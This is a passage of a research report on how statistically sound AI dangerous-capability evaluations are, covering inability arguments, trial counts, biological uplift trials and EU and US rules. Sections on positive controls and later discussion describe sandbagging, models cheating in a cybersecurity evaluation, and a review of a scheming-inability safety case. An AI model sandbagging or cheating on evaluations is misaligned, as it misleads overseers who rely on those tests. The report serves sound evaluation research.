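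Goemans and colleagues list objections to each step. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks their model does badly on. Volunteers in a baseline study may not try as hard as real attackers. A government might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the evaluators cannot match.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a seven-part fragment of the template. To be 95 percent confident in the whole fragment, a developer would have to be 99.3 percent confident in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95 percent confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would be only about 70 percent. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the argument needs all of them. A developer might reach higher overall confidence with several separate arguments for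 the same conclusion. Even so, Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3 percent to be very hard to reach for judgments about uncertain future events.

The AI Security Institute considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but becomes less confident in it as test results approach the danger threshold. In cybersecurity, the best models now succeed at very hard tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes the Institute's hardest simulated network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both models solved it on every completed run.

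GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network, but those failures would be poor evidence that it is harmless. A model that cannot break into a well-defended network might still get into a small company with weak defences, so failing a harder test rules out less. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's easier exercise, which simulates such a company. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had limited that model's release largely because of its skill at turning flaws into working attacks. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) describes evaluators moving to more realistic tests as models master the old ones.

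### A test that puts the burden of proof on the developer

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no effect, so a developer can get a favorable result by testing too little to find one. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reverses the assumption. Its test starts by assuming that the model succeeds at a dangerous task at least as often as some threshold rate, p₀. The developer may conclude that the success rate is lower only if its results would be surprising at p₀.

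The evaluator runs n independent trials and counts k successes. It then calculates the probability of seeing k or fewer successes if the true rate were exactly p₀:

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) p₀ⁱ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials succeed. If the result is 5 percent or less, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p₀.

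When the model never succeeds, the formula reduces to (1 − p₀)ⁿ. The highest success rate consistent with n straight failures, at 95 percent confidence, is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, applies the same formula to robots that never fail a test. After 20 trials without a failure, a robot's true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9 percent.

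If a model fails to show a dangerous capability in all of 100 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent at the same confidence takes 299 trials without a success, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same two figures for tests of whether a model produces harmful output. If the model succeeds once, ruling out 1 percent takes 473 trials.

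Attackers can try more than once, so the success rate per attempt understates their chance of succeeding. If a model succeeds 3 percent of the time, 100 independent attempts give about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At 0.1 percent, 1,000 attempts give a 63 percent chance. The threshold should therefore depend on how much time and money an attacker loses with each failure, and on how likely the failure is to be noticed. A rate of 1 percent might be tolerable if each failure wastes months in a laboratory, but not if it costs a few cents and nobody notices.

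A strict test can also fail a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. Suppose the evaluator runs 299 trials and allows no successes. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the threshold, still has about a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once and so failing the test. Running more trials and allowing a few successes makes this error less likely. For planning such a test, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide power curves, which show the chance that the test clears a model whose rate is below the threshold.

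The test can also be run sequentially. After each trial, the evaluator compares how likely the results so far would be under the threshold rate and under a lower rate, and stops when one makes them much more likely than the other. If the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantee with up to 40 percent fewer trials on average. The evaluator has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because continuing until the results look favorable provides no guarantee.

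Testing more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a model is exactly at the threshold on ten capabilities, ten independent tests at the 5 percent level have about a 40 percent chance of making that error. The Bonferroni correction, one of two corrections that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt, divides the 5 percent by ten, which raises the number of trials for each capability from 299 to 528. A developer needs the correction if it publishes ten separate conclusions, but not if it releases the model only when all ten tests are clean, because a model at the threshold on any one capability has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that test, and so of being released.

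Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative results came from tests with too little statistical power for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. Kaur's preliminary review of nine developer documents found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Academic practice is not much better. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

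The standard formula for error bars can also mislead. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, warns against using it when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. If a model fails all 100 trials, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the evaluator had proved success impossible.

Even when calculated correctly, 95 percent confidence may not be enough when the risk is a catastrophe. Kaur derives how strong the evidence must be from how bad each of the two possible errors would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be either. The test must then shift the odds by a factor of 100 toward the model being acceptable. If a dangerous model would succeed on 1 percent of attempts and an acceptable one on 0.5 percent, the tested model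 must fail 915 attempts in a row. If both rates are ten times lower, it must fail 9,204 in a row.

### Repeated tries at the same task

Evaluators often run a task several times because a model's answers vary. Those runs are not independent. If a model lacks knowledge that the task requires, a tenth failure adds little evidence beyond the first nine.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar runs of the same task are. It is 0 if two runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task ends the same way. With m runs per task, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Survey researchers have used this formula since the 1960s, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to AI. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent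 runs that would give the same precision.

Suppose a model attempts 30 tasks 10 times each and never succeeds, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent trials. The model's true success rate could therefore be as high as about 5.3 percent, compared with 1 percent if all 300 trials were independent. The table compares this design with others, assuming the same ρ and no successes.

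| Design | Total trials | Approximate independent trials | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 tasks, 1 try each | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 tasks, 3 tries each | 300 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 30 tasks, 10 tries each | 300 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 30 tasks, 100 tries each | 3,000 | 59 | 4.9% |

Multiplying the tries by ten in the last row gains almost nothing because, at this correlation, a task counts for at most two independent trials, however often the evaluator repeats it. An evaluator with a fixed budget usually learns more by writing new tasks than by repeating old ones.

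The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when models rated the same item ten times. Rating an item is very different from breaking into a network, so this shows only that 0.5 is not an extreme value. At 0.93, the 300 trials would count as about 32, and a success rate as high as about 9 percent would still be possible. If every trial fails, the results don't vary, so an evaluator cannot estimate the correlation from them and has to use a figure from elsewhere, perhaps from a stronger model's results on the same tasks.

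The 5.3 percent is also approximate. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the earlier formula is only a rough guide, and recommends modelling the correlation directly. One such method, the beta-binomial model, gives each task its own success rate and puts the limit in this example at about 3.4 percent. By either method, reporting the result as 300 independent trials greatly overstates the evidence.

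An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks the model completes, or how reliably. A model with a 1 percent rate over 100 tasks might occasionally succeed on any of them by chance, or it might always fail 99 of them and always complete the other, which is the only one an attacker needs to find.

Developers can obscure their counts by changing what they treat as a trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Evaluators also cannot count an expert's hundred successive prompts as separate trials if each builds on the last; in Kaur's framework, the whole session is one trial.

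### What no sample size repairs

All of these calculations apply only to the tasks and conditions in the test. Kaur notes that a clean result places no limit on what happens elsewhere unless the evaluator can justify some link between the test and those other settings.

Bean and colleagues found that evaluators rarely choose tasks in a way that would justify the link. Only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling for any of their tasks, and fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. About half offered evidence that they measured what they claimed to. One example of poor task selection is mathematics tests borrowed from exams that forbid calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it handles awkward ones. Most of these benchmarks do not test for dangerous capabilities, but a capture-the-flag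 exercise can have the same fault if its designer always leaves one neat way to break in.

The problem is worse for dangerous capabilities because evaluators cannot run the real task. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that nobody can watch an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help. Evaluators can instead check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Human trials come closer to the real task, but they are expensive and their volunteers are not attackers.

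The best proxy for an inability argument is an easy step that the attacker cannot avoid, because a model that cannot help with that step cannot help with the attack. Failure on a step that is harder than the attack requires, or that the attacker could avoid, is much weaker evidence. Sampling more tasks can help if they all belong to a family that the evaluator can define. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. In one of its settings, the number of tests required depends on a measure of how much the environments differ. However, attackers can choose environments that the evaluator left out.

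Running more trials cannot correct errors caused by weak elicitation. For example, repeating GPT-4 Turbo's first test thousands of times would not have shown what the model could do with better tools. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further work brings little gain, and to set thresholds low enough to leave a margin for later improvements.

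Kaur proposes a positive control, a check familiar from chemistry and medicine, in which the evaluator runs the same procedure on a model already known to have the capability. Suppose the procedure brings out the capability in 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly reports it in 10 percent of acceptable ones. A single clean result then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. A passive set of prompts that detects the capability in a dangerous model once in a thousand tries would need roughly 4,400 clean trials to produce the same shift. But if the procedure reports danger in 85 percent of acceptable models, a clean result multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Many developers have suitable comparison models, but Kaur found that almost none publish this rate.

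A positive control is less informative if the new model responds to testing differently from the comparison model. The new model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Every trial would then fail for the same reason, so a thousand failures may give little more evidence than one that the model lacks the capability. The comparison model might still show its full ability under the same procedure, making the test seem better at detecting the capability in the new model than it is.

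In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging hypothetical and less relevant to human misuse than to models pursuing their own aims. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models had cheated during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Cheating raises a score while sandbagging lowers it, but either one stops the score from measuring the model's ability. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in such evaluations.

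The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a chapter on AI measurement, warns that developers will optimise for a benchmark once their regulatory standing depends on it. That usually means raising scores, but a developer making an inability argument benefits from low ones. It could therefore gain from using poor tools, a small elicitation budget or badly chosen tasks, and a confidence interval would not reflect any of these problems.

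### Declaring and justifying the assumptions

Test results do not show these weaknesses, so *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators make developers write them down. For an existing model, a developer would have to justify its assumptions that it considered every relevant threat, that its proxy tasks are necessary steps towards the harm, and that it adequately drew out the model's abilities. For claims about future models, a developer that relies on warning signs would also have to show that those signs will appear before the danger does, and early enough for its next round of tests to catch them.

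Outside experts would review the justifications, and the developer would publish them unless doing so would alert attackers to new methods. Regulators could halt development, and some deployments, if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about human misuse, where evaluators need only be better than attackers at drawing out the model's capabilities. They see no current way to justify the assumption that evaluators have drawn out the full capabilities of a model acting on its own.

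Other researchers are more optimistic about some inability arguments. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates dangerous-capability evaluations as potentially strong evidence when the developer can show a large margin of safety, as with GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever tools people add. Kaur also argues that clean results have some value. A run of 520 straight failures multiplies the odds in favour of a 0.5 percent success rate over a 1 percent rate by about 14, but it multiplies the odds in favour of 0.05 percent over 0.1 percent by only 1.3.

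Neither reply fully answers Barnett and Thiergart. In cybersecurity, the best models no longer have the margin that GPT-2 had. Kaur's calculation covers the success rate under one procedure, and Kaur agrees that a clean result is almost no evidence of whether another procedure would succeed. The remaining disagreement is about whether evaluators can stay ahead of the people they worry about, especially a government with a stolen copy of the model.

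The proposal for outside review has been partly tried. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's scheming argument. They found that the developer had not defined "severe harm" or specified whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. They also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, citing a faulty software update by the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 without any stealth. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the relevant abilities on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

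The review suggests that declaring assumptions is worth the effort, since outsiders found important gaps with little help from the developer. Applying Barnett and Thiergart's halt rule in every case is harder to defend. A developer that cannot justify an inability claim may still have good safeguards, and the 2011 banking guidance let banks use models they could not fully validate if they added other controls. The rule makes more sense for a model that might defeat the developer's safeguards. It would also need faster reviews, because this review took three months and the reviewers expect developers under commercial pressure to want a quicker answer.

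## Randomised trials of biological uplift

Randomised uplift trials measure how much a model helps people perform a task. Testing the model alone might not show this, because a person might supply what the model lacks or be unable to follow its advice. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task, and compare the results. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a difference too large to attribute to chance probably comes from the model.

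Of all the evidence about biological misuse, these trials are the most like a lender's outcome data, because they record what people managed to do. But the task is a harmless exercise, and finishing it is a stand-in for carrying out an attack. Medical researchers would call this stand-in a surrogate endpoint, as when a drug trial measures blood pressure instead of strokes. Later studies can check whether patients with lower blood pressure had fewer strokes, but uplift trials have no such follow-up.

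Developers need these trials more as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models have quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biology tests and outscored human experts. A developer cannot base an inability argument on tests its model passes. The developer can still argue that a model with excellent textbook knowledge would not help a novice do practical work, and a trial with novices can test that argument.

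### The Claude Opus 4 trial of May 2025

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, checked seven leading developers and found that only Anthropic had reported an uplift trial (*Human uplift trials*, 2025). Anthropic described the trial in the documentation for Claude Opus 4, released that May.

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, or 2.53 times the control score. Every participant made critical errors. Anthropic called this a controlled trial but did not say whether it assigned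 people to the groups at random.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but the company judged it too close to rule out the need for stronger protections.

That caution made statistical sense because the reported results were compatible with a ratio of 2.8. Anthropic reported the two averages as 25 ± 13 and 63 ± 13 percent without defining the ±. If 13 points is the standard deviation among nine people in each group, a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If it is the standard error of each average, the interval runs from below 1 to above 7.

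The trial could not have reached the upper threshold, a ratio of 5, however capable the model was. The control group averaged 25 percent and nobody can score more than 100 percent, so the ratio could not exceed 4.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which adds stronger filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security against theft of the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had not determined that the model needed this standard, but its policy required stronger protections for any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below a capability threshold. A small, noisy trial is good enough to justify adding protections under this policy, because the policy requires them when there is doubt. The same trial would have been poor support for releasing the model without them.

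Outsiders could not check much of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard, cites the trial as an example of valuable evidence that may be less useful if third parties cannot examine the methods.

### Biology problems on a computer

When consultants grade a written plan, the score depends heavily on their judgment. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used problems with answers that could be scored more directly. The 57 participants, all novices in biology, worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those in the control condition could search the internet but not use AI. The others could use several leading models from the first half of 2025.

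Participants' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to over 17 percent with them. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but an odds ratio compares odds, and accuracy with models was about three and a half times as high as without them.

The interval rules out chance as the whole explanation, but the design was weaker than a full randomised trial. Only the 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds were randomly assigned to a condition. The other ten, who had backgrounds such as English or philosophy, alternated between working with and without models. Those ten did all the multiple-choice and short written tasks, so the results for most of the problem sets come from a few people answering many questions.

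On one long virology task, the control group averaged 58 percent and the group with models averaged 53 percent, so the models gave no advantage. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the need for help finding it. Uplift therefore depends on the control group's resources as well as on the model.

On many of the problem sets, the models alone did better than novices using them. An attacker who learned to use the models well might gain more than the average participant did. The study was not part of a developer's release decision, and most of the models were already public when it began.

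### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work, had a very different result. It recruited 153 people around Boston who had little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The participants worked without an instructor in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

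The main endpoint was completing three core tasks, done with harmless material, that together modelled the process of making a virus. The researchers registered this endpoint before the trial began, and the people assessing the samples did not know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

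Other results leaned towards uplift. On one core task, 69 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a single statistical model, which estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so the estimate is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a finding.

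The trial came too late to affect the release of the models it tested. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

### What the null result leaves open

This null result, meaning one that shows no statistically significant difference, is compatible with the model either substantially lowering or substantially raising novices' success rate. If 66 out of 1,000 determined novices (6.6 percent) would succeed without a model, the interval allows for anywhere from about 16 (1.6 percent) to more than 170 (about 17 percent) succeeding with one.

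The trial had too few successes to narrow this range. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the treatment group to finish. Given the success rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success.

The table shows roughly how many people each group would need for a 95 percent chance of detecting a given uplift, if 6.6 percent succeed without a model. It uses a standard approximation and two significance levels.

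| True uplift | Success rate with the model | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 times | 9.9% | 1,800 | 2,750 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | 530 | 800 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | 160 | 250 |
| 5 times | 33.0% | 50 | 80 |

A trial with 76 people per group is large enough to detect a fivefold uplift but far too small to detect a doubling. Whether its null result is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous, and someone has to decide that before seeing the data.

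An equivalence test makes that decision explicit. The researcher sets a limit in advance and claims that uplift is acceptably small only if the whole confidence interval falls below it. Hong and colleagues' interval would pass a limit of 5 and fail a limit of 2. It would also just pass Anthropic's 2.8, but if one more person had succeeded with a model and one fewer without, the upper end would have been about 4. Like the reversed tests for rare successes described earlier, an equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the danger is absent.

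Researchers disagree about which error a trial should guard against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a strict 0.5 percent significance level for new causal claims. This reduces the risk of reporting an uplift that isn't real, but makes a real uplift easier to miss unless the sample is much larger. The strict level suits a scientist who wants to establish that models help, but it would make a reassuring result easier to get for a developer claiming that its model gives no uplift.

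*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies. It argues that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision and would learn more from a rich description of how people work with AI. Later work on the Boston trial showed that such descriptions are valuable. But Anthropic did face something close to a yes-or-no decision over Opus 4's safeguards, and it needed a measured effect to compare with its thresholds.

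### How far the tasks and participants stand for an attack

Measured uplift was large for written plans and computer problems but uncertain in the laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the AI Security Institute also found a large effect on planning, with non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol with AI as with the internet alone. One explanation for the difference is that planning is the easy part, and novices then fail in the laboratory because they lack "tacit knowledge", the practical skill people pick up by doing the work.

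The records of the Boston trial suggest that this explanation is incomplete. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One of the core tasks began with choices that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 29 used a correct combination in their final attempt. Twelve people in the group succeeded at the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56).

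The 29 may also have been the more able participants, so the whole group might not have reached 41 percent with better advice. Still, the models gave bad advice on a step that required no manual skill, and better models could fix that. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more broadly that lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection against misuse.

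The laboratory trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, could not ask anyone for help and could not study outside the sessions, whereas a real attacker might work for years with accomplices. These differences push the result in opposite directions, so nobody can say whether the trial overstated or understated the success rate of real attackers. The effect of these differences on the ratio between the groups' success rates is even harder to determine.

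The trial may share the problem that the Supreme Court found in *Albemarle*, where the people studied differed from the people the tests would screen. Four in five of the Boston participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They reasonably match the people Anthropic's threshold concerns, who have basic technical backgrounds. But they were paid volunteers with four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. More determined people might have got more out of the models, although participants who used them more heavily did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

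### Results that arrive after the next model

The Boston trial ended on August 22, 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results on February 18, 2026. Two newer models came out during the trial, and the researchers added them partway through. By November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues had found that current models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants.

Developers now allow much less time for outside testing than a laboratory trial needs. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that the biosecurity nonprofit received access to the model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, and that OpenAI released the model on November 17. An eight-week trial that started on the day of access would have ended on December 21, almost five weeks after the release, and the results would still have needed analysis.

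Delay weakens null results more than positive ones. If newer models are at least as helpful as older ones, uplift found with an old model probably persists with its successors, but a finding of little or no uplift may not hold for the next release. A developer could use the Boston trial as evidence about mid-2025 models but would need a separate argument to apply the result to a model released in late 2026.

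The Opus 4 trial avoided this delay because it took two days and measured only written plans. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real-world scenarios. For now, trials that approximate those scenarios more closely take longer.

### Uplift as a core safety measure

Despite these problems, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that uplift should become a core measure of AI safety, because existing tests don't show whether a person could use a model's harmful answer or could have found it with a search engine. Benchmarks measure what a model knows, and "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, usually stops once one appears.

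Vaccaro and colleagues propose that every study compare people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift ratio is the score of people with the model divided by the score of people alone. The model-only score shows whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers. Each study should have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Researchers who find no significant uplift should run an equivalence test before claiming that the model is safe.

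The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead. A rise in the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 percent is a fivefold uplift but adds only 4 successful people per 1,000, while a threefold rise from 20 to 60 percent adds 400. Vaccaro and colleagues also propose treating an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without the model, as a sign that the model has created a new capability. In a small study, this could easily happen by chance. If 5 percent of people can do a task unaided, a control group of ten has a 60 percent chance of containing none of them. Regulators would need both success rates as well as the ratio.

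Vaccaro and colleagues would deal with substitute outcomes by rating tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking that results on a safe task predict results on similar ones. In their main text, they require predictions to explain more than 25 percent of the variation, but in an appendix they would accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6 percent. Even the stricter threshold can be checked only on tasks that researchers are willing to run, so they would still have to assume that the results carry over to a real attack.

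An obvious objection to such trials is their cost, since the Boston participants were paid for roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory. Developers can share that expense, and the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the Boston trial. A shared trial cannot show which company's model helped most, because participants can switch between models. But if it convincingly ruled out a large uplift from all the models together, it would be good evidence that none of them provides a large uplift on its own.

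The slowness of trials is harder to address. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and saving trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. This would need many comparable trials, but their review lists nine public evaluations with different tasks and scoring methods, several without published figures. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, describes standard task libraries and reusable testing systems as emerging solutions. These would shorten the preparation but not the weeks participants need to do the tasks. Trials in other fields can also be slow. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of 157 people on cybersecurity challenges that ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

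Trials also raise ethical problems, because even harmless exercises can teach skills with dangerous uses, and a detailed report could help an attacker. The Boston researchers obtained approval from an ethics board and had biosecurity and national security experts review the risks of publication. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep confidential registers of study plans, so that qualified auditors can check the methods without the public seeing them. These precautions make trials acceptable, but they don't make the tasks more like a real attack.

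The remaining objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more for the worst risks and will come sooner. Experts already have the skills that most Boston participants lacked, so even modest help might be enough. Developers have good reason to test novices, because some of their thresholds are about novices and novices far outnumber experts. But a trial with novices can't show that a model would not help trained virologists. That would require a trial with trained virologists, and there are so few of them that a developer would struggle to recruit enough to detect anything but a very large effect.

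## What AI laws and standards now require of evaluations

A trial large enough to rule out a dangerous amount of uplift is slow and expensive, so a developer has little commercial reason to run one unless the law requires it. California and New York require large developers to publish information about their evaluations, and Illinois will also require annual audits from 2028. Only the European Union has official rules on how good an evaluation must be, the issue Regulation B addresses for credit scores.

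### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains in detail how. Signing it is optional, and developers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Even for signatories, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

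The Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour". Their results must be accurate for the conditions of the test (internal validity) and a fair guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere (external validity). Other researchers must also be able to get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions (reproducibility). Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed all three qualities for EU evaluations, along with a fourth, portability, when no standards for such evaluations existed.

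The Code lists "large enough sample sizes" and "measuring statistical significance and statistical power" among the ways to show internal validity. Power matters most for an argument that a model lacks a capability. But these are only examples, and they include no numbers, so the Code does not specify how low a success rate the tests must rule out.

The Commission could still base an objection on other parts of the Code. Signatories must normally define "measurable" risk tiers and apply them with a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation. If a developer defines its tiers so that a 1 percent success rate is dangerous, 100 straight failures are too few to show that the model's rate is lower.

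The external validity requirement is easier to satisfy because a developer may show external validity by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. Honest documentation helps a reader judge the test, but it doesn't make the test more realistic, for example by making a capture-the-flag exercise more similar to an attack on a bank.

The Code is more demanding on elicitation. Evaluators must be at least as able as the relevant attackers to draw out the model's capabilities, and they must test it with tools like those it will have when deployed. A developer that tested a model without web search and then sold it with web search would break this rule. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety justification, it must repeat the assessment before releasing the change. It must usually update its report on its most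 capable models every six months, which is a firmer schedule than Regulation B's "periodic" revalidation.

Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators. These evaluators need relevant expertise and must be financially independent of the developer, but they don't need a licence. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, described earlier, took 15 weekdays from first access to final report.

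A developer may skip the outside evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify as similarly safe, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". A short benchmark would rarely be precise enough to show this. If two models each score about 50 percent on 100 questions, and their answers are treated as independent, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 14 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 4,800 questions, though usually fewer if both models answer the same ones.

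The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, receives a report with the results of all relevant evaluations and, for each one, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples can show what a test looked like, but they are a poor check for errors. If a broken tool had spoiled 10 percent of the runs, five random samples would miss the problem 59 percent of the time. The Office may ask for more, and would need to whenever a low score was central to the developer's argument.

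### Publication in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law does not cover models trained with less computing, however capable they are. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions.

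The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" subjects such as setting capability thresholds and using outside evaluators. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publicly summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outsiders were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law sets no minimum number of trials and doesn't require the developer to reveal how many it ran.

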